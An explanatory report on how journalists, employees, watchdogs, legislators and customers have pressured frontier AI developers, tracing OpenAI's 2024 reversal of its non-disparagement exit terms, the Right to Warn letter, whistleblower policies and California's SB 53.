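# How outside parties have changed the conduct of frontier AI developers

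## Who outside an AI company can put pressure on it, and how

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their managers decide how to test a model, when to release it and what to tell the public about its risks. People outside management have at times changed those decisions. They include journalists, former employees, watchdog groups, legislators, people who sue, paying customers, and the attorneys general of US states, who enforce consumer law and supervise charities. They also include current employees who act in public instead of going through their managers.

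Until 2026, a frontier developer that skipped a promised safety test usually didn't have to answer to a regulator, only to people who noticed. The companies had written most of the promises themselves and could rewrite them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety rules and follow them. The legislature's findings, which open the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, describe the rules then in place as voluntary and the companies' reporting as uneven. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with the frontier AI laws enacted in New York and Illinois.

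### What the companies promised

Most disputes between developers and outsiders are about a few kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for the safeguards that each level of risk requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Frameworks usually tie safeguards to thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, for instance, required stronger protection for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks. All twelve covered safeguards on release, but only eight set conditions under which the company would halt development. *Evaluating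 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders trying to hold a company to them could hardly determine whether it had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

A model card, or system card, is the report a company publishes with a particular model, covering its capabilities, testing and safeguards. Outsiders look to it for evidence that the company applied its framework to the product now on sale. The commentary *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* traces the card's growth from a short release summary into the public result of a long series of risk policies, safeguard reports and external reviews. Anybody can see that a card is missing or late, but because the company writes the card itself, showing that a published one is misleading generally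 takes someone who knows what happened inside the company.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, previously the practice of only a few. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, and the frameworks were due before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each company also agreed to define the point at which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that point. The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty (full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Companies are also to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in checking them, so a company could comply by explaining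 that nobody does.

Four more companies signed later. But six of the original sixteen had no framework on METR's December 2025 list, ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Companies had also been slow to act on an earlier pledge. Four developers agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. A dated written promise still gives critics some help even when no court will enforce it, because a journalist can check whether the company met the deadline.

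### Tripartism

The idea of giving outsiders a formal part in enforcement is older than the AI industry. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, called it tripartism and offered it as a guard against regulatory capture, in which regulators come under the undue influence of the industry they regulate. (*Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, a paper from Georgetown's law school, traces the theory of capture to an article by the economist George Stigler in 1971.)

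Their argument starts from a puzzle about cooperation from the political scientist John Scholz. An agency regulates a factory that emits sulphur. The factory can make an honest effort to comply or evade the rules, and the agency can be flexible or go by the book.

| | Flexible agency | Agency that goes by the book |
|---|---|---|
| Factory makes an honest effort | 100 tons removed; factory pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; factory pays $4 million |
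| Factory evades | 50 tons removed; factory pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; factory pays $3 million |

The factory saves money by evading the rules whatever the agency does, and the agency removes more sulphur by enforcing them rigidly whatever the factory does. So the factory evades, the agency is rigid, and both end up worse off than if they had trusted each other. Cooperation becomes worthwhile when the same people meet year after year, because each can punish the other's bad faith the next time. Unfortunately, this contact also lets a firm win over its regulator.

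Ayres and Braithwaite model this by letting the agency care partly about the firm's interests. If $V_a$ is the agency's original payoff, $V_f$ the firm's, and $\alpha$ the degree of capture, the captured agency's payoff is $(1-\alpha)V_a + \alpha V_f$. Now let $T$ be the payoff for exploiting a cooperative partner, $P$ the payoff when both sides are hostile, and $S$ the payoff for being exploited. In the version of the game where the two sides' payoffs mirror each other, a captured agency that lets a cheating firm off receives $(1-\alpha)S + \alpha T$. It stops punishing once that exceeds $P$, which happens when

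$$\alpha > \frac{P-S}{T-S}.$$

With the usual textbook values of 5 for $T$, 1 for $P$ and 0 for $S$, the threshold is one fifth. An agency need not be anywhere near bought for enforcement to fail. (Ayres and Braithwaite do not regard all capture as bad. A regulator who gives some weight to a firm's costs is less likely to pile pointless demands on a firm that is already behaving well.)

Tripartism gives a public-interest group all the information available to the regulator, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. The group can then act against the firm if the regulator will not. A captured regulator can no longer let a firm off on its own authority, and the group can also make trouble for officials who ignore violations.

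Workplace safety is the clearest case. An elected union representative joins the government inspector's tour of the plant, attends the meeting at the end, receives the report and later correspondence, and can take up the enforcement action if the inspector drops it without good reason. Most Australian states had moved roughly in this direction when the book came out. The power to sue is much older. *Tripartism* (1991), the earlier article version of the argument, cites *qui tam* suits, in which a private person prosecutes on the state's behalf. English law relied heavily on these suits in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries.

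The watchdog can be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose that rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, stand ready to replace a representative who has become too lenient. A group may also have influence simply because it might turn up. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations had the resources to sit on only about fifty of the committees that wrote product standards. It trusted the standards body to warn it when a new committee mattered to consumers, because that body knew the federation would probably find out anyway and cause political trouble.

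Ayres and Braithwaite call their own case "purely theoretical", and they say tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no power base and no information. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that it underrates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that giving some of them regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Much like Ayres and Braithwaite, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) says civil society needs resources, access to information and institutional channels, and that even then it cannot substitute for the state.

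### What outsiders in AI have lacked

Of the powers tripartism would give outsiders, the one they have most consistently lacked in AI is the power to sue over a broken safety promise. A member of the public who catches a developer ignoring its own safety framework has no contract with the company and ordinarily no injury to show a court. California's SB 53 made such a breach punishable, but only the state's attorney general can bring the case. People harmed by a product can sue over the harm, but that is a separate claim from one over the broken promise.

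Outside parties have been able to get information and a seat inside the company, but mostly on the company's terms. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SE Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

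SE Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which hosts some of those employees. This raises a concern in light of a study of ninety-six Australian regulatory agencies, discussed by Ayres and Braithwaite, which found that agencies were more likely to avoid prosecution when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and recruited many of them from that industry. Frontier AI is a single industry with a handful of companies, and the people able to evaluate its models often know the people who build them. These ties do not make METR's findings wrong, and its deep access can bring out facts that no journalist would get. But an evaluator who finds a problem still needs somebody else to make the company fix it.

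### How pressure works, step by step

That "somebody else" is central to how outside pressure works in practice. The thing that makes refusal costly for a company is a lever: a legal veto, a lawsuit, a cache of leaked documents, a large customer's contract. The people who know what went wrong often have no lever of their own, and the people with the strongest levers often learn of the problem from a newspaper. Pressure that succeeds therefore tends to pass from hand to hand:

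1. Information comes out.
2. An audience with a lever takes it up.
3. Refusal becomes costly for the company.
4. The company responds.
5. The response lasts, or it decays.

Suppose a fictional developer called Larkspur promises in its safety framework to give outside testers four weeks with every new model before release. A tester who got only three days tells a newspaper and hands over the dated emails. The story annoys readers, but Larkspur declines to comment, and nothing happens for two weeks. Then a lawyer at a hospital chain that buys Larkspur's models sees the story. The chain's contract lets it leave if Larkspur departs from its published safety rules, so the lawyer writes to ask whether it has. Larkspur could lose the account if it doesn't answer, so it admits the lapse and gives the testers four weeks with the next model. A year later, with a rival's launch a few days off, Larkspur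 gives the testers nine days, and none of them reports it.

The process can stop at any point. If the tester had kept quiet, the hospital would have had a strong contract but no reason to invoke it. A former employee might keep quiet to avoid losing vested equity under exit terms like those OpenAI once used. If no customer had held such a contract, Larkspur could have waited out the embarrassment. Some kinds of pressure need little publicity. An attorney general can demand documents directly, and any user with a grievance can cancel a subscription. But one cancellation costs a large company almost nothing, so users have to act in large numbers, and that usually takes a story they have all read.

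### Telling whether the pressure caused the change

A company that changes course after criticism may have been about to do so anyway. Neither side's account is neutral, because campaigners like to claim victories and companies like to describe concessions as long-standing plans. Several kinds of evidence help show whether the criticism caused the change, but some are much better than others.

Timing is the easiest kind of evidence to establish and also the easiest to read too much into. Frontier developers release models and revise policies so often that some change will follow almost any critical article. A short gap between criticism and response is still some evidence of influence, particularly if the change answers the specific complaint. If Larkspur restores exactly the four weeks that the newspaper said it had cut, coincidence is hard to believe. A new advisory council would be much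 weaker evidence. Timing is most decisive when it shows that the company acted before the criticism reached it, which rules pressure out.

The company's own account of why it changed is worth considering, along with what the company gains by giving it. Crediting critics may encourage more criticism, so executives have a reason to thank users for their feedback instead, which makes them look gracious at little risk. An admission that the old practice was wrong is stronger evidence, because it can be used against the company in a lawsuit.

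Internal documents are the best evidence of whether outside pressure changed a company's conduct. An email in which Larkspur's head of sales warns that the hospital account is at risk, followed by an order to extend the testing period, would nearly settle the question. Such documents mostly reach the public through leaks, lawsuits and official investigations, so the most bitter disputes are the best documented, and a company that quietly gave way after one phone call may leave no record.

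If a company planned a change before it was criticized, that is evidence that the criticism did not cause the change. For example, any signatory of the Seoul commitments that published its first framework in early 2025 was meeting a deadline it had accepted the previous May, whatever its critics were demanding at the time. But companies shelve plans, and pressure can save a plan or bring its date forward. Judging the effect of pressure therefore requires comparing the company's plan before the criticism with what it eventually did.

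Rivals that weren't criticised can serve as a rough control group. If they made the same change in the same months, a new law or a shared deadline is the more likely cause. If only the criticised company changed, the case for pressure is stronger. But pressure on one company can also affect its rivals. A developer that sees Larkspur nearly lose a hospital chain may lengthen its own testing period before anyone asks, much as the Australian standards body kept the consumer federation informed to avoid trouble. The comparison would then wrongly suggest that pressure had changed neither company.

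## Leaked contracts and OpenAI's reversal on departing employees' equity

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The promise was secret, so few people outside the company knew about it. Within a week of the first press report, OpenAI apologized, dropped the terms for future departures and released most of the people who had signed. So many of the contracts leaked that the reversal can be traced almost day by day.

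### How the contract worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which work much like shares. Units vest over time, and startup employees tend to think of vested equity as pay they already have. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff couldn't sell units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy units from staff at a set price. OpenAI had held three tender offers by June 2024.

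Under the documents that set up the holding company for OpenAI's staff equity, departing employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past grievances, so a new hire who read that condition had little reason to worry. The release OpenAI gave departing employees was much broader. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that it banned them for life from criticizing the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that tried to count the people affected, quotes a further clause that made signers liable, with no upper limit, for all damages OpenAI might incur from a breach.

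In return, signers got only the units they had already earned. This weakened the agreement legally, since a contract normally requires each side to give the other something new. One person who signed later said they had recently received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But few departing employees had time to get such advice. In two cases documented in Piper's second Vox report, the offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect their equity.

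Most people signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI's new paperwork replaced the threat to take away his units with a threat to bar him from future tender offers unless he signed. With no public listing expected soon, that would have left him with no way to sell his units.

### The choice facing a departing employee

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and left in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI generally smarter than humans). He refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated it was roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

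Another departing employee with the same $2 million might have a few criticisms of the company but no firm plan to publish them. If this person thinks there is a one-in-four chance that OpenAI will carry out its threat, refusing to sign costs $500,000 on average. Even at one in twenty it costs $100,000, which is a lot to pay for a freedom they might never use. Signing is also risky, because a careless blog post ten years later could in principle lead to a ruinous claim for damages. But that risk is distant, while the employee could lose the units within days. People who have already signed could help the employee judge how serious the threat is, but their own agreements forbid them to discuss it.

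So the threat could work even if OpenAI never cancelled any units. It also made former employees' silence hard to interpret, because an outsider who noticed that they rarely criticized OpenAI might have concluded that they had few complaints.

### From 14 to 23 May 2024

On Tuesday 14 May, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who led the company's long-term safety team with him, resigned immediately afterward. Leike's whole statement was "I resigned." Fortune (2024) described their exits as the latest in a series of departures by safety staff, including Kokotajlo's. People began to ask why departing employees said so little.

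In posts on Friday 17 May, collected in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Piper's first report came out the same day. OpenAI hadn't answered her request for comment in time, but after publication a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, as her sources inside and around the company understood it to be, and the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

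Altman, the chief executive, apologized on Saturday. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he hadn't known about it but should have. He also said that former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him and he would fix it. Those who had promised never to criticize the company would therefore have to ask him for permission to do so.

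Vox's second report, on 22 May, reproduced the contracts. That day Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap took questions about them at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI also told Vox that it would remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and contact former employees to release them.

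On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI sent former employees the memo, telling them that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. On its face, this covered Kokotajlo, who had believed he was giving up his units. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. The release excluded anyone whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them.

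### What the signatures added

Former employees said OpenAI had threatened their equity. By 18 May, Altman had acknowledged that the provision existed, called it a mistake he hadn't known about, and said that nobody had lost any equity. Former employees could describe the pressure in detail from experience without knowing which of the company's leaders had approved it.

OpenAI executives had signed the leaked documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Lightcap had signed the restrictive agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, in three places. Those documents gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Vox asked how those clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI didn't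 directly answer.

Altman may have signed the documents without knowing about the clause, since chief executives sign many papers that their lawyers prepare and may not read every page. But Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". It is also harder to claim that the whole company was unaware, because someone had rewritten the threat when a former employee challenged it. Kwon took the blame for how long the provision had been in place, which he said was since 2019.

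### Whether the reporting caused the reversal

OpenAI said it was already fixing the problem. Altman wrote on 18 May that the team had been revising the standard exit paperwork for "the past month or so", and Kwon told employees that the team had caught the provision about a month earlier. This is plausible, because Kokotajlo had left in April without signing and other departing employees were disputing the terms that spring, which gave the company's lawyers reason to look at the clause again. If OpenAI's account is right, the first pressure came from former employees, before any journalist had written about the clause.

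But OpenAI was slow to act on whatever it had noticed. Exit paperwork with the old terms and Lightcap's signature is dated as late as 29 April, which by Kwon's rough dating was after the team had caught the problem. Revising the paperwork would have helped only people who had not yet left. In his apology, Altman invited the hundreds who had already signed to get in touch, but he mentioned no plan to release them. OpenAI offered that release four days later, by which time Vox had the signed contracts.

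The concessions also match the complaints closely. Piper first reported that OpenAI threatened people's equity, and that night the company promised not to take it. Critics then pointed out that the old promises of silence still applied, and OpenAI lifted most of them. The company faced other bad news in the same fortnight, including the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers. That may have made it keener to settle at least one dispute, but it doesn't explain why it settled this one with these particular concessions.

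The reaction of OpenAI's own staff probably made it hard for the company to refuse to change course. According to Vox's sources, the first report caused a firestorm inside the company. Current employees had a direct interest because they too would someday leave with vested units. Altman also had particular reason to care what they thought, since an uproar among staff and investors had helped bring him back within days after the board fired him in November 2023.

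This is strong evidence that the reporting caused OpenAI to release former employees. It is weaker evidence that the reporting caused the new exit paperwork, which OpenAI might have changed anyway, though perhaps later and without telling anyone.

### What the release left in place

The memo's legal force was uncertain. The original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. Some former employees received an email releasing them from the non-disparagement clause, while others were told only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One recipient noticed that the email let him criticize OpenAI but didn't lift the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he asked OpenAI for permission to announce his release and got it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and around the start of June only five had publicly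 confirmed their release. This is weak evidence that the others were still under the ban, since some may have had nothing to say or worried that they still couldn't mention the agreement.

Other things besides the clause also kept people quiet. A former employee who had moved to METR, the evaluation group, had signed the release and said that losing money was never a consideration. This person felt more restrained by ordinary confidentiality agreements and by the informal ways a company can make life harder for a critic or the critic's friends. The memo affected neither. Kokotajlo, who signed nothing on leaving, still had confidentiality obligations from his time at the company.

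OpenAI also kept the power to decide who could sell units. The exit papers had let it exclude anyone it judged to be violating company policy, and the holding company's terms let it buy out former employees at "fair market value" whenever it chose. That phrase alarmed people who had reported the fair market value of their units to the tax authorities as $0 when they received them. In late May a former employee wrote to ask whether OpenAI would ever use these powers, and hadn't heard back when CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) came out on 11 June. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity or forced a repurchase at $0, and that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else. Although the price was the same, in at least two tender offers former employees could sell only up to $2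 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

OpenAI reversed most of these policies within two weeks. In a document described in CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), it promised current and former employees the same sales limit, let former employees working for competitors take part in its tender offers, and said it would not enforce the buyout clause. Current employees would still have priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

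These promises applied to the next big sale, in December 2024. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (Goldman, 2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $10 million each to the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI guaranteed the full $10 million to current employees but only $2 million to former ones, which had previously been the most they could sell. Eligible holders had $2 billion of stock to sell, and SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion. If everyone had sold as much as possible, the $400 million shortfall would have fallen entirely on former employees. The rule gave current employees priority, but it applied equally to critics and admirers of the company. The following August, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported plans for a $6 billion sale in which former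 employees were again among the sellers.

No court or regulator has found OpenAI liable over the exit terms, and the company reversed them before anyone had to test its liability. Lawyers disagreed about its legal risk. One told CNBC that OpenAI's treatment of people who joined competitors left a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit, while Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, said that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over the resale of their shares.

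Former employees have since used their freedom to criticize. Some signed the Right to Warn letter that June, some complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a group later filed a court brief against the company's plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI doesn't seem to have reinstated the terms. In July 2026 the researcher Andrew Ho left OpenAI and, the next morning, advised his former colleagues on X to sell their shares while they could, saying the frontier labs were overvalued. He had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he couldn't sell them until the company had gone public and a waiting period had passed. He didn't describe that restriction as depending on what he said about OpenAI.

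## Employees' demands for a right to warn and the reporting policies that followed

In May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, but their confidentiality agreements remained in force. Current employees also risked being fired if they spoke out. On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the release, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published a letter asking for a right to warn the public.

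### The letter of June 2024

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees and two former ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI scientists, endorsed the letter.

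In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to tell anyone. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

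Suppose that in 2024 an engineer at Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier, found that a new model gave usable help with making a pathogen, and that managers planned to release it anyway. If the engineer had reported accounting fraud to a regulator, the law would have forbidden Larkspur to retaliate. But probably no statute required Larkspur to test for help with pathogens, so the law might not have protected an engineer who reported the model.

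The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
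4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle was the most demanding for companies. The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, people should try it first, but until then they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. A company could therefore have prevented most leaks by building a channel that its staff trusted. Companies still had reason to object, because each employee would decide whether the channel was adequate, and an employee who judged badly could publish something useful to a rival or an attacker.

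OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which it later said it had set up in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). That was before both the letter and the first press report on the exit contracts, so neither can have caused it. But reports to the hotline went to the company itself, an arrangement the signatories distrusted.

### The complaint to the SEC

Employees did have some protection under securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, has a rule against impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had written to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, alleging that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. The whistleblowers said the agreements required staff to waive any whistleblower award and to get the company's consent before giving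 confidential information to federal authorities. They also said the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A tip that led to a $20 million penalty would earn the whistleblower at least $2 million, about what Kokotajlo thought he was giving up in equity when he refused to sign. The alleged waiver removed a payment that might have allowed employees to afford to report. The consent requirement was worse, because employees who asked for permission would have identified themselves to the company before any regulator knew of the problem.

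Being privately held gave OpenAI little defense. In September 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

Five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to OpenAI that July, asking among other things whether it would stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, a longtime sponsor of whistleblower laws, asked Altman for proof that the agreements had changed. Altman posted on X the same day that OpenAI had voided its non-disparagement terms in May. His post didn't address whistleblower awards or consent to speak to regulators. The SEC has announced no penalty against OpenAI over the agreements, but it usually keeps its investigations confidential, so this doesn't show whether it looked into the complaint.

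### OpenAI's two policies

OpenAI told the Post that its whistleblower policy protected lawful disclosures, but no frontier developer had published such a policy until OpenAI did in October 2024. In the three-page document, OpenAI (2024) promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, and told staff that it did not prohibit reports to the SEC and other agencies. This addressed part of the employees' complaint, but the company committed to investigating only misconduct, meaning breaches of law or of its own policies. It would refer a concern about a product launch to the team in charge of that launch.

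OpenAI published its reporting policy after five months of press reports and letters from Congress about how it treated its staff. Other frontier developers had faced far less of this pressure and published nothing comparable at the time. This suggests that the pressure led OpenAI to publish, though no internal document has confirmed it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit in Berlin, then tried to get the other companies to follow. Its Publish Your Policies campaign, set out in AIWI's *AI Companies*, asked developers to publish first their whistleblowing policies and then their results, such as how many reports they receive and how many of the people who make them later leave. AIWI argued that these policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, so publishing them does not reveal secrets to competitors. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name,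 responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

AIWI also reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy, comparing it with Transparency International's principles for internal reporting systems and the European Union's whistleblower directive. Legal scholars and practitioners checked the analysis, and AIWI sent OpenAI's leadership 13 recommendations, five of which it called critical. One of its concerns was the large role in handling reports given to the legal team, whose duty is to the company. On 12 January 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page replacement. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counted eight of the 13 recommendations as wholly or partly met, including three of the five critical ones, two of them only partly.

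The new version of the policy (OpenAI, 2026) puts the compliance team in charge of the process and makes AI safety concerns a separate category, which includes failures to follow the company's safety framework. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For complaints such as retaliation, it may check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after the case closes. OpenAI also told staff that they don't have to notify the company before going to an outside authority, which directly addresses one of the allegations made to the SEC. Neither version mentions whistleblower awards.

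However, the 2026 policy dropped OpenAI's express 2024 ban on staff trying to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously. OpenAI does assure staff that it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify them.

Safety concerns also get a weaker review than misconduct does. The compliance team asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. If a Larkspur employee reported under such a policy that testing was too short, the reviewers might find that the head of research had known of the concern and approved the launch anyway. They could then close the matter without deciding whether the testing was too short.

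OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when AIWI's findings arrived. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, eleven days before OpenAI published the new policy, which refers to the law. The law probably explains why OpenAI revised the policy when it did. AIWI more plausibly influenced details such as the follow-up with people who complain of retaliation, which SB 53 does not require. But AIWI took many of its recommendations from published standards that OpenAI's lawyers could have read themselves.

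### The other developers

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in an online comment that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, about two weeks after the first report on OpenAI's contracts and three days before the letter. The pressure on OpenAI appears to have changed Anthropic's practice. That October, Anthropic promised in its safety framework that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. It has since published a policy on reporting breaches of the framework. In mid-2026 AIWI still listed OpenAI as the only company with a public whistleblowing policy, presumably because Anthropic's covers only those breaches.

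Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI acknowledge having whistleblowing policies but have not published them, according to AIWI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scored the developers' whistleblowing systems before OpenAI's 2026 revision. Google averaged 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Google scored highest without publishing its policy, so employees and outsiders have to rely on the grader's assessment. All five companies scored zero for letting people appeal the outcome of an investigation and for measuring whether their systems work.

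None of the five has publicly met all four of the letter's principles.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism about risks, no threat to equity | Mostly met: it dropped the exit terms and released most people who had signed, but not those with mutual clauses | Met on paper for safety concerns | No public policy; for exempting safety reports from such clauses, the Future of Life Institute gave Google 7 out of 10 and the others 0 |
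| 2. Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly met: an anonymous hotline, possible referral to a board committee and freedom to approach regulators, but no independent expert body | Partly met: an anonymous route for reporting breaches of its framework | No public policy; for anonymous reporting, Google and Meta scored 10 and xAI 5 |
| 3. Freedom to raise concerns in public, trade secrets aside | Partly met: former staff can criticize, but the policy protects current staff only when they report internally or to authorities | Partly met: the promise on non-disparagement covers public safety concerns | No public policy to check |
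| 4. No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Not met, except in narrow cases under EU law | No public commitment found in its framework; scored 10 for protecting disclosures to the media | No public policy; on the same item Google scored 10 and the others 0 |

The scores for media disclosure should be read with some caution, because OpenAI also received a 10 although its policy at the time said nothing about going to the press. The institute may have relied on European law or on information from the company. OpenAI's 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct and mentions protection for public disclosure only in an appendix for EU countries. The law in those countries can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, or who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

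### What the law protects

A company's promise not to retaliate may give employees little protection in court. AIWI points out that American technology companies usually employ people at will, so they can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and that contracts often preserve this power whatever a policy promises. AIWI also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases. Most people try their employer first, so the figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, but it does show that people who report internally can still face retaliation. The Supreme Court has held that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, don't cover people who report securities violations only to their employer.

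SB 53 gave some employees a protection that the letter's signatories had said was missing. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employees can also report violations of SB 53. They may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on the report. If a fired employee shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

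Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. AIWI noted that OpenAI's 2026 policy does not explicitly commit to monthly updates or quarterly briefings, though the company may provide them in practice.

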